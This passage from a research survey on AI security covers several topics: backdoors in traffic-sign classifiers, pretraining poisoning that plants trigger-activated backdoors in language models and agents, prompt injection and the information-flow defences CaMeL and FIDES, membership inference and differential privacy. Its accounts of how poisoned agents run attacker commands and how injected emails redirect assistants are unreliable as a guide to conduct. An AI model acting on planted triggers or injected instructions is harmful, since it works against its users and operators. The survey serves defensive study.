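| Backdoor: yellow square | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Backdoor: picture of a bomb | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Backdoor: picture of a flower | 90.2% | 93.7% |

The flower network's average accuracy was slightly higher than the honest network's, so a customer who checked only the average would have had no reason to reject it. But accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3 per cent for the honest network to 84.7 per cent for the flower network and 76.3 per cent for the bomb network. A customer who checked each type of sign separately might have complained about the drop, but would still not have found the backdoor. The attack also worked on a real stop sign near Gu and colleagues' office. When they stuck a yellow Post-it note on it, the network classified it as a speed-limit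 sign with 95 per cent confidence.

Another version mislabelled signs marked with the yellow square, without targeting any particular wrong label. It classified only 1.3 per cent of the marked signs correctly, against 82.0 per cent for the network without the backdoor, so the sticker was not simply covering up the signs. The backdoor also partly survived when the researchers retrained the network on clean images of Swedish signs. The retrained network classified 74.9 per cent of clean images correctly, against 72.7 per cent for its counterpart that never had a backdoor. On images with the sticker, its accuracy was lower than the counterpart's, at 61.6 per cent against 70.2 per cent.

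These backdoors left traces, unlike the undetectable ones that Goldwasser and colleagues constructed. Some neurons in the network activated only when the sticker was present, so an auditor who already knew about the sticker could have found those neurons.

### 250 documents

Gu and colleagues gave their attacker control of the whole training process. Companies that build large language models normally train the models themselves, but on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. In earlier experiments, researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of this text, such as 0.1 per cent. Larger models train on more text, so on that assumption they would be harder to poison.

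In October 2025, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested the assumption by training 72 language models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (Souly, Rando and colleagues, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They trained each size on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a standard ratio for efficient training, and also trained the two smallest sizes on half and twice as much text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text and ran every combination three times.

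The experiment used a harmless backdoor that was meant to make a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. None of the models learned it from 100 poisoned documents, but 250 were enough at every model size tested.

| Parameters | Training text (tokens) | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for the same share as in the smallest model |
|---|---|---|---|
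| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 830 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 5,400 |

The researchers scored the gibberish by its perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text. They counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50, and by the end of training it had risen by more than 200.

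The experiments tested only three document counts, so the "near-constant" number of poisoned documents a model needs could vary between 100 and 250 across model sizes without changing the table. The training records reduce this uncertainty, because models of different sizes picked up the behaviour after seeing similar numbers of poisoned documents, especially in the runs with 500. A plausible explanation is that larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the greater quantity of clean text. The limit that differential privacy places on poisoning also depends on the number of poisoned records rather than their share.

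The pattern held when Souly and colleagues resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success depended on the number of poisoned examples, even as their share of the data ranged from 0.1 to 5 per cent. A poisoned Pythia scored within one percentage point of the original on eight standard benchmarks. They also tested fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a task. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to switch languages more than 80 per cent of the time, whether the full set held 1,000 or 100,000 examples.

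Further training can weaken such backdoors. Fine-tuning on examples of German questions answered in English cut the attack's success rate to almost zero in Pythia. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples cut it to below 30 per cent. But these examples targeted the planted behaviour directly, and a developer would have to guess what that behaviour was before writing them.

Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive the full training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, or whether more complex behaviours need more documents. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, read more into the result, taking it to suggest that a small number of samples can poison language models of any size. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) is more cautious. That caution is justified because producing gibberish is much simpler than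 stealing data, and the largest model tested was far smaller than the leading ones.

### Later evidence on scale and persistence

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) partly answers the question about later training. Hu, Hu and colleagues trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1 per cent were poisoned to make the model run a command chosen by the attacker. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that types commands on a computer.

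The backdoor survived all three stages of clean training. When the trigger was ordinary text that could appear in a user's request, the largest agent ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 per cent of prompts. The figures for the two smaller agents were 51.9 and 13.1 per cent. This measure can be far higher than the success rate per attempt, since an attack that worked 8 per cent of the time on every prompt would score about 93 per cent. With a rare string as the trigger, even the largest agent reached only 10.5 per cent.

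Ordinary tests did not reveal the poisoning. After the first stage of training, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5 per cent on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3 per cent for a clean model. Without the trigger, the poisoned agents produced the attacker's command in at most 0.06 per cent of samples.

Hu and colleagues trained every model on the same amount of text, so they did not test whether the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant as the training data grow. Most of their runs also used far more poison than Souly and colleagues did. In those runs, 0.1 per cent of the 100 billion training tokens were poisoned, which is 100 million tokens, or about 240 times the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. But the largest model's backdoor still worked some of the time at a rate of 0.0005 per cent. That is 500,000 tokens, close to the amount Souly and colleagues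 used, and the behaviour it produced was much more harmful.

Larger models were more vulnerable in these tests, but not in all tests. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes poison that makes a model favour one of two named things without a trigger. After instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40 per cent of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15 per cent. All three models are small, and a preference that shows in every answer may be easier to train away than a behaviour that appears only with a trigger.

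The share of poisoned data does affect general quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse models became at predicting clean text as the poisoned fraction $\varepsilon$ of their training data grew. The loss of quality was roughly proportional to $\varepsilon^a$, where $a$ varied with model size and training time. They did not measure backdoors, so their result doesn't conflict with the near-constant count of poisoned documents needed to create one. If a larger dataset dilutes the general damage from 250 documents but leaves the backdoor working, ordinary quality tests become less likely to reveal the poisoning as models grow.

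### Instructions hidden in data

A poisoned model has learned something its owners did not intend, but prompt injection can also work on a model that has not been poisoned. An adversary hides instructions in content that a language model will read, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them against the wishes of its user or operator.

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) gives the example of an agent that repairs software. The developer's prompt $p$ tells the model to fix the problems in a bug report, and the report is the data $d$. The application joins the two into one text, $p\,\|\,d$, and gives it to the model, so anyone who can file a bug report can add instructions of their own. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) explains that the same layers of the network process the whole text as a single sequence of tokens, with no hard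 boundary between instructions and data. Developers can mark where the outside content begins and tell the model not to obey it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls such markers useful but not a firm security boundary, since nothing forces the model to follow them.

Whether this counts as an integrity failure depends on the definition. For Banerjee and Aarne, integrity means that an AI system is free from secret or unauthorised modifications. In the bug-report example, nobody has modified the model, and it is following instructions, as its developers trained it to do. An integrity check on the model file would find nothing. But the agent's owners meant it to take instructions only from them and their users, so when it follows a stranger's instructions, it is not behaving as they intended. Prompt injection could also count as a robustness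 failure, but it is hard to specify a useful perturbation set when strangers may write anything in an email.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) compares prompt injection to SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers solved that problem by fixing the structure of the database query before inserting the visitor's input, so that the database could treat it only as data. Natural language has no grammar that would allow the same fix. Sometimes the user also wants the model to follow instructions in what it reads, as when they ask an assistant to complete the tasks in a to-do list.

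*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that models cannot prevent prompt injection perfectly if they represent instructions and data in the same way, without an enforced separation. The proof does not rule out such models in which injection rarely succeeds. But a low failure rate on known attacks gives limited assurance of security when attackers can keep rewording their instructions until one works.

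### Tracking where information came from

If the model can't enforce the boundary, the software around it might be able to. CaMeL, from researchers at Google DeepMind, and FIDES, from a Microsoft team, were both published in 2025. They record where each piece of information came from and use ordinary program code to limit what it can trigger.

Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how CaMeL divides the work between two language models. The privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. The quarantined model reads emails and web pages and extracts what the plan needs, but it cannot use any tools. An ordinary interpreter runs the program, tags every value with its source and permitted readers, and checks these tags against a policy before each use of a tool. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts this with a sandbox, which restricts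 the whole program. If a sandbox permits email at all, an injected instruction can send out private data by email.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, which lets the planning model choose its steps as it goes. Each piece of data carries an integrity label, either trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label that lists its permitted readers. Anything made from several pieces takes the strictest combination of their labels. For example, a text based on one trusted and one untrusted document is untrusted. If Ann, Bob and Carla may read one document and Bob, Carla and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carla may read the combination.

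### One email task, step by step

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise her three latest emails and send her the summary on Slack, a workplace chat service. A stranger wrote one of the emails, which tells the assistant to forward her mailbox to an outside address. An unprotected agent reads all three emails itself and may obey. Costa and colleagues work through a similar task, which in FIDES would go as follows:

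1. The planning model receives the user's request, which carries the label "trusted", and asks to fetch three emails.
2. The system labels the emails untrusted and stores them in a variable. The planning model receives only the variable's name, `emails_0`.
3. The planning model asks a quarantined model to summarise `emails_0`. The quarantined model reads the stranger's instruction and may even try to follow it, but it has no tools. It can only return text, which the system stores as `summary_0` with the label "untrusted".
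4. The planning model asks to send `summary_0` to the user. The policy requires that the decision to send and the choice of recipient come from trusted information. Both came from the user's request, so the check succeeds.
5. The system replaces the variable's name with its contents and sends the message.

The stranger's instruction never reached the planning model, which chooses the actions. If that model had opened `emails_0`, everything it did afterwards would have carried the label "untrusted", and the policy would have blocked every outgoing message, including the legitimate one.

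Some tasks cannot be planned without information from the emails. If the user wants a calendar entry whenever someone asks for a meeting, the plan depends on whether an email contains such a request. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model's output to yes or no and pass only that answer to the planning model. The stranger can then influence that one bit but cannot insert text into the planning model's input.

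These designs turn the problem partly back into one of protocol security. Just as the British bank lost money because nothing tied a PIN to an account, an unprotected agent is vulnerable because nothing ties an instruction to the person who gave it. The labels supply that link, much as Anderson and Needham advised designers to state in each message whose it is. The policy is also a set of written rules, so engineers can read it to find and fix omissions.

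Nikolaou and colleagues added a step to CaMeL that checks a plan before it runs. The step translates the plan into a diagram of its possible states and searches every path for a rule violation. One rule allows a security agent to disconnect a computer from the network only after a human team has approved it. CaMeL alone would detect a missing approval only when the agent tried to disconnect the machine, perhaps after hours of work.

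### The cost in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in four simulated settings and a set of injection attacks. With GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, an unprotected agent carried out the attacker's instructions 152 times. A defence that removed unneeded tools beforehand still allowed 20 successful attacks. FIDES allowed none with its policies enforced and 21 with them switched off. The protection therefore comes from the policy check rather than from the model's resistance to injections. This helps against attackers who adapt, because rewording an email doesn't change its label.

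The next table gives the percentage of tasks completed when nobody was attacking.

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no policies | Ordinary agent with policies | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Average of the four | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completed 8 per cent more tasks than a basic agent working under the same policies. However, its completion rate was 34 percentage points lower than that of an agent with no protection.

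Some of this loss is intended. Several banking tasks require the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the policy forbids when the file is untrusted. Other failures happened because GPT-4o mixed up variable names or used tools wrongly or unnecessarily. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model that makes fewer such mistakes, FIDES completed 68 per cent of the travel tasks instead of 41. Better models should reduce these errors further, but they cannot complete tasks that the policy rules out.

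CaMeL also reduces the number of tasks an agent completes, by an amount that depends heavily on the kind of work. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (2026) found that CaMeL completed fewer AgentDojo tasks than an unprotected agent, and cites a result of zero for CaMeL on AgentDyn, a benchmark whose tasks continue beyond the first request. A plan written in advance can't easily deal with surprises. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), plans for operating a computer through its screen needed 41 tool calls and 40 branches on average, compared with 5 and 4 for AgentDojo. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* proposes a different system, which completed about as many AgentDojo tasks as an unprotected agent. However, the test assumed that the user approved every disclosure of data, and people who face constant requests for approval may stop reading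 them.

### False answers and trusted models

The policy in the email example controls which actions the assistant takes, not whether the summary is true. The stranger could include instructions in the email for the quarantined model to write an empty summary, or to report that a meeting has been cancelled, and FIDES would deliver the result. Costa and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest a stricter policy that also requires the message itself to come from trusted sources. That policy would block all summaries of a stranger's email, including accurate ones.

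This gap affects how the researchers count attacks. AgentDojo's automatic scoring recorded three successful attacks against FIDES with its policies on. Costa and colleagues inspected these cases and reduced the count to zero, excluding those in which the policy had blocked or permitted the action, or the attack had changed only some text. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) reports a similar case with another system. An attacker planted a recommendation for hotel B in the reviews of hotel A. The agent booked hotel A, as the user had asked, but quoted the reviews, including the recommendation. The paper treats this as a scoring error because the policy allows public reviews to reach the user. That is a fair judgment of the policy, but a user who trusts the answer may still book hotel B next time. Villa and colleagues count the integrity of outputs as part of integrity, along with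 that of input data and the model.

FIDES's confidentiality guarantee is also incomplete, because it controls where data goes directly but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choices. In the calendar example, someone who sees a new entry learns that an email asked for a meeting. Preventing every such inference would mean forbidding the agent almost any visible action after it had read something private.

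FIDES also assumes that the language models are trustworthy, so it cannot be relied on to stop a backdoor in the planning model. Hu and colleagues' most effective trigger was ordinary text that could appear in a user's own request. FIDES would label that request "trusted" and give the same label to the harmful action that followed, so a rule that only trusted information may trigger an action would not block it.

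## Experiments on privacy: what outputs reveal about training data and inputs

A model can leak its training data even if it has not been poisoned and does not follow unauthorized instructions. Accuracy and stability offer little protection because they concern which answer the model gives, while an adversary trying to tell whether a record was in the training data looks at the model's confidence in that answer. Stability may even help the adversary, because repeating a query returns the same confidence.

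Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10. With a common training recipe, the networks correctly classified 99.9 per cent of their training images and 93.6 per cent of new images. Their confidence differed much more, with average losses corresponding to a probability of 99.7 per cent for the correct label on a training image but only 80 per cent on a new one.

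A model generalises well if it handles new data about as well as its training data. Better generalisation narrows the confidence gap only on average. A network could treat 9,999 of its 10,000 training records exactly as it would treat new ones and memorise the last, perhaps because that record resembles no other. The average gap would be close to zero, but the person behind the memorised record would have no privacy.

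### The likelihood-ratio test

To find such a record, an adversary needs to know how confident a model would be about it without having trained on it. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, estimate this with reference models, another name for shadow models. Their test works as follows:

1. The adversary collects data similar to the target model's training data and trains many reference models, half of them with the record in question and half without it.
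2. The adversary reads the probability $p$ that each reference model gives to the record's correct label and converts it to a score, $s = \ln(p/(1-p))$. On this scale the scores roughly follow a bell curve.
3. The adversary fits one bell curve to the scores of the models that trained on the record, and another to the scores of those that did not.
4. The adversary queries the target model, calculates its score, and divides the height of the first curve at that score by the height of the second.
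5. If this likelihood ratio is above a chosen threshold, the adversary concludes that the record was in the training data.

In an invented example, the target model gives the correct label of each of two photographs a probability of 95 per cent, which is a score of 2.94. All the bell curves have a standard deviation of 1.

| | Unusual photograph | Easy photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of models that did not train on it | 1.0 (73%) | 4.0 (98.2%) |
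| Average score of models that did | 3.0 (95.3%) | 4.5 (98.9%) |
| Target model's score | 2.94 (95%) | 2.94 (95%) |
| Likelihood ratio | 6.6 | 0.52 |

If the adversary starts at even odds that each photograph was in the training data, the estimated probability rises to 87 per cent for the unusual photograph and falls to 34 per cent for the easy one. An attack that applied a single confidence threshold to every record would treat the two alike.

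By a classic theorem in statistics, comparing likelihoods detects at least as many true cases as any other test with the same rate of false alarms. The theorem would apply exactly if the adversary could compare the likelihood of the whole model with and without the record in its training data. Carlini and colleagues compare only the model's confidence, using estimated distributions, so a stronger attack may exist.

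They trained 256 reference models for most of their experiments. Each CIFAR-10 model takes six minutes to train, so the full set takes about a day on one machine. The same models can be used to test every record, because each record is in the training data of half of them.

### Why a few confident guesses matter more than average accuracy

Carlini and colleagues compare two hypothetical attacks on a population of 100,000. Attack A determines with certainty whether 100 particular people's data was used in training and guesses at random for everyone else. Attack B has a 50.05 per cent chance of being right about each person. Both average 50,050 correct answers, but attack B is useless against any individual.

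They therefore judge attacks by two rates. The true-positive rate is the share of members the attack identifies, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members it wrongly calls members. They recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1 per cent.

Judging real attacks by how many members they identify at a low false-positive rate changes their ranking. On a CIFAR-10 classifier, an older attack that used a single threshold was right 60 per cent of the time but identified no members at a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent. The likelihood-ratio test was slightly more accurate overall, at 63.8 per cent, but identified 8.4 per cent of members at the same false-positive rate.

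When an attack flags someone as a member, the chance that it is right also depends on how rare members are. Suppose that 10,000 of a city's million residents are in the training data. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, an attack wrongly flags 990 of the 990,000 residents who are not. The next table combines this example with the detection rates that Jebreel and Sánchez measured on CIFAR-10 for the standard version of the test.

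| Training method | Accuracy on new images | Members identified | Share of flagged residents who are members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common recipe | 93.6% | 10.3% | 51% |
| Stronger measures against overfitting | 94.1% | 2.7% | 22% |
| The same, starting from a network trained on ImageNet | 97.0% | 0.5% | 5% |

Overfitting means learning quirks of the training data in a way that makes a model less accurate on new data. The measures against it included distorting the training images and randomly switching off parts of the network. They improved both accuracy and privacy on CIFAR-10, but lowered accuracy by about one point on a harder set with 100 classes.

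Even against the last network, the attack identified about five times as many members as random guessing, which would identify 0.1 per cent. A simplified version of the attack identified 0.8 per cent. The experiment measured leakage only of the CIFAR-10 images, so it does not show whether the network leaks information about the ImageNet photographs it was first trained on.

A model that generalises well can still leak more than a model that generalises less well on a different task. Carlini and colleagues' CIFAR-10 models classified 90 per cent of new images correctly and their ImageNet models 65 per cent, while both classified all their training images correctly. The CIFAR-10 models were nevertheless easier to attack at low false-positive rates.

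A real attacker would find fewer members or make more mistakes than the attacks in these experiments, because the experiments set the threshold using records whose membership was already known. When Jebreel and Sánchez set the threshold using only reference models, the false-positive rate often missed its target. On the CIFAR-10 networks with stronger measures against overfitting, the target was 0.001 per cent and the average rate was 0.033 per cent.

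### Membership tests on language models

The likelihood-ratio test takes a lot of compute for language models because the attacker has to train each reference model from scratch. For *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 reference models with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters, similar to OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2. They trained each one on a random half of a fixed pool of web text, so they knew exactly which documents were members of its training set.

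For their main comparison, they followed common practice by training each model for one pass over its data, with about 20 tokens per parameter. They attacked models of each size using 128 reference models. They report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1.

| Parameters | AUC |
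|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.683 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

The attack beat chance at every model size but never reached 0.7. Hayes and colleagues had expected similar results across sizes, because they increased the amount of training text in proportion to model size, and they don't have a settled explanation for the uneven pattern. When they trained every size on the same 8.3 million documents, larger models leaked more.

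The attack was more successful when models trained on the same text repeatedly. Against a model with 44 million parameters, its AUC was 0.620 after one pass through the training data, but 0.744 after two passes through half as much text. Against a 140-million-parameter model trained for ten passes, the AUC reached 0.797. Adding reference models helped only up to a point, since doubling their number from 128 to 256 raised the AUC by just 0.2 per cent.

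Documents seen late in training were easier to identify than those seen early, and longer documents tended to be easier too. For many documents, though, the result could change with the random order of the training data.

Membership and memorisation differ, so an observer may learn that a document was in the training data without being able to recover its text. Of the 1,000 documents with the highest scores in the 140-million-parameter model, 713 were in the training data. Hayes and colleagues gave the model the first 50 tokens of each document and calculated its chance of producing the next 50. Even for the training document that was easiest to extract, an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90 per cent chance of success.

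### Tests that work without the model

Several earlier studies had reported better results, with AUCs of about 0.8, using attacks that take little compute and need no reference models. Many of these studies took their members from before a model's training cutoff and their non-members from after it. In one benchmark, the members were Wikipedia articles from before 2017 and the non-members were articles written after 1 January 2023.

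*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that other researchers tried to tell these articles apart with a program that only counted words. It identified 94.7 per cent of the members at a false-positive rate of 5 per cent, far better than the best attack on the benchmark. In this kind of test, called a blind baseline, the program has no access to any language model, so here it could only have detected changes in subject and style.

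In June 2026, Wang and colleagues published a fairer comparison. They took a saved copy of a model from partway through training and used earlier training text as members and later text as non-members. Developers shuffle their training data, so the text just before that point should resemble the text just after it. Their blind baselines scored between 0.490 and 0.505, as expected when the two groups are alike.

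Wang and colleagues then tried six published attacks on Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The AUCs ranged from 0.487 to 0.513, and none was significantly above chance. These results are consistent with those of Hayes and colleagues, whose attack relied on reference models. Wang and colleagues lacked the resources to train such models, and they cite the earlier result as evidence that stronger attacks can work.

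The same flaw affects sound recordings. *Membership Inference Attacks against Large Audio Language Models* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) describes an attack on a model that answers questions about audio. On LibriSpeech, a collection of recordings of people reading aloud, the attack reached an AUC of 0.938. A blind test based on acoustic features such as pitch and loudness reached 0.998, because the training and test recordings sounded different. On two collections without such differences, attacks on this model and a related one scored between 0.489 and 0.524.

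Dong and colleagues argue that some real leakage remains and that it depends on the pairing of a speaker's voice with particular words. On a collection of parliamentary speeches, replacing the speakers with a synthetic voice cut the AUC from 0.620 to 0.484. However, a blind acoustic test scored 0.667 on the same speeches, so the synthetic voice may have lowered the AUC only by removing differences between the recordings. On a better-matched collection, the AUC fell from 0.519 to 0.498, a very small drop that is consistent with their argument.

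### A training run decided by coin flips

An experiment from October 2026 shows most clearly how much a single document changes a language model. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated the last 50 billion tokens of the official training of OLMo 2, an open model with 1 billion parameters. They prepared 7,814 pairs of documents, matched by source, length and difficulty, and flipped a coin to decide which document in each pair to insert into the training data. The officially released model had read the same data in the same order without the inserted documents, so it served as an almost perfect reference.

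The main results come from 4,832 pairs of documents that were new to the model and used only once in training. Training on a document raised the probability of each of its tokens by about 2 per cent on average, compared with its partner. The effect was easy to detect across thousands of pairs, but it varied so much between documents that it rarely identified an individual one. With the ideal reference, the attack had an AUC of 0.767 but found only 3.8 per cent of members at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. If one document in 500 were a member, more than 99 per cent of the documents flagged as members would be non-members.

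Differences in the quality of the reference model explain much of the disagreement between earlier studies. The last column of the table below gives the number of matched pairs an investigator would need for an 80 per cent chance of showing that a whole collection was in the training data.

| Reference model | AUC for one document | Matched pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| None (best attack) | 0.566 | – |
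| Public version from before this stage of training | 0.603 | 87 |
| Model trained on the same data in another order | 0.745 | 14 |
| Official model without the inserted documents | 0.767 | 13 |

A publisher with a large archive may therefore be able to show that a developer used it, while a patient with one record usually cannot. The publisher would also need similar documents that the developer did not use. Banaei and colleagues found that training a model on research papers also made other research papers more probable, and that this shift was larger than the effect of training on a particular paper. Someone who compared papers with unrelated text would mistake the effect of training on other papers in the field for evidence that the model had trained on those papers.

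Some documents were much easier to identify than others. With a separate threshold for each type of text, the attack found 52 per cent of short posts from a question-and-answer website, but only 5.5 per cent of research papers. Repetition made papers easier to identify, and the attack found about 79 per cent of those that the model had been trained on eight times, though this estimate is based on only about 100 pairs.

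The effect of training documents on the model also faded partly over time. Documents from early in the run had at most 21 per cent of their peak effect by the end. The training that turned the model into an assistant left 89 per cent of the average effect that remained.

### What a failed attack shows

Wang and colleagues' null result is good evidence that the attacks they tried do not expose typical documents in models like Pythia. It cannot rule out a small leak, because their AUCs had a standard error of about 0.013. Banaei and colleagues ran a larger test and found small signals, with AUCs of 0.517 to 0.566 for attacks of the same kind.

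A failed attack provides little evidence about stronger attacks or different ways of training. In *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and compared their attack with the best earlier one. At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, the earlier attack identified 17.5 per cent of the fine-tuning examples and theirs identified 66.3 per cent, so an auditor using only the earlier attack would have missed most of the leakage. Their attack looks only at places where the model's top prediction was wrong and checks whether fine-tuning still made the right word more probable.

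Ilić and colleagues took the usual precaution against overfitting by keeping the version of each model that did best on separate validation text, but the method of fine-tuning made a much larger difference. When they adjusted all of GPT-2's parameters on news articles, the attack found 82.6 per cent of members. It found 1.5 per cent when they used LoRA, a method that trains only a small set of added parameters and needs less computing power. For Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, the figures were 99.0 and 17.6 per cent, so LoRA's near-perfect protection on GPT-2 did not carry over to the larger model.

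Medical text can leak in the same way. In *What Hard Tokens Reveal*, Jawad, Xiao and Wu (2026) fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on a public set of clinical notes. They identified 42.5 per cent of members at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. On a set of synthetic notes, they identified 8.2 per cent.

Attacks give only a lower limit on leakage, whereas differential privacy guarantees an upper one.

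### Differentially private language models

In 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter language model trained with differential privacy from the start. Applying the method only during fine-tuning would leave the much larger body of pretraining text unprotected (VaultGemma Team, *VaultGemma*, 2025).

At each training step, the software calculates how each piece of text would change the model's parameters. It shrinks any change above a fixed size, sums the changes, and adds random noise to the total. This limits how much any single piece of text can influence the model. Each step used about 518,000 pieces of text, because in a large batch the noise is smaller relative to the changes the texts have in common.

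The guarantee is $\varepsilon \le 2$ with $\delta \le 1.1\times10^{-10}$, which limits an adversary who starts at even odds to 88 per cent certainty. It protects a sequence of 1,024 tokens, rather than a person or a document. The training data could include the same document up to seven times, and each copy counts as a separate item. For a short text that appears in seven sequences, the effective $\varepsilon$ rises to 14, which allows odds of about 1.2 million to 1. A secret that appears on many web pages gets hardly any guaranteed protection.

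Privacy came with a large loss in capability. The table gives scores in per cent on three standard tests.

| Test | VaultGemma (1 billion parameters) | Gemma 3 (1 billion, not private) | GPT-2 (1.5 billion, not private) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

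The VaultGemma Team compares VaultGemma's results to those of ordinary models from about five years earlier. Some of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 may come from VaultGemma's use of Gemma 2's older design and training recipe.

To test for memorisation, the VaultGemma team took about a million samples of training text, gave the model 50 tokens of each, and checked whether it continued with the next 50. The team found no exact or near matches, whereas every earlier Gemma model had produced some. The test does not measure membership inference, which can succeed even on documents that nobody can extract. VaultGemma's users have to rely on the mathematical guarantee for protection against that attack.

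Later work found that training with differential privacy can make a language model's writing less factually accurate, which ordinary measures can miss. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on Wikipedia articles it had not seen. They asked it to write articles on the same topics and counted the share of its claims that the originals supported. For articles about AI, the share was 37.7 per cent without differential privacy, 33.8 per cent at $\varepsilon = 16$ and 31.6 per cent at $\varepsilon = 8$. The model had scored 32.9 per cent before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning at $\varepsilon = 8$ apparently did not improve its accuracy.

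The private model often replaced rare facts with false ones rather than leaving them out. Ramesh and colleagues found that the noise spreads probability over more possible next words, including wrong ones. Yet the private models often did better on perplexity, the usual measure of how well a model predicts text, so a developer who checked only perplexity would have missed the problem. VaultGemma also made more factual errors than ordinary Gemma models.

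Differential privacy does not remove all leakage in practice either. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) compares several methods for preventing Llama models from repeating names from their fine-tuning data. Differential privacy protected a 1-billion-parameter model best, but no method stopped the leaks entirely.

### Recovering what a user typed

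Differential privacy in training does not protect a user's prompt. As a language model processes a prompt, it computes long lists of numbers called hidden states, which can contain the entire prompt. A company might store or share these numbers as if they were anonymous because they look meaningless to a person.

Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tried to reconstruct ten-token prompts from the hidden states of GPT-2's last layer. They assumed that an attacker has these hidden states and a copy of the model. They recovered 66.9 per cent of the prompts exactly, and 97.5 per cent when they let the search consider more candidate words. The prompts were short and the model is old, so these success rates may not hold for long conversations with current models.

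A mathematical proof gives reason to expect that the information survives in larger models. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that two different prompts almost never produce the same hidden states in models of the standard design. They also made billions of comparisons in six language models and found no match. The proof treats the model's numbers as exact, while real computers round them. It also doesn't apply to systems that deliberately discard detail, such as the roadside camera that reduces each image to two bits.

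Most outsiders see only a model's answers. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension of the proof to the probabilities a model assigns to every possible next word, which some services partly reveal. A written answer contains much less information, and many different prompts could produce a reply of "yes". But *PTP* (2026) describes a method that can sometimes reconstruct a prompt almost word for word from a single written response. An earlier text-only method needed about 64 responses to the same prompt and mostly produced prompts similar in meaning to the original.

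## Experiments in which improving one objective changes another

Researchers test whether privacy, integrity, robustness and reliability are independent in practice by changing one property of a model and measuring another. If they were independent, a developer could improve one without affecting the others.

### Adversarial training and membership

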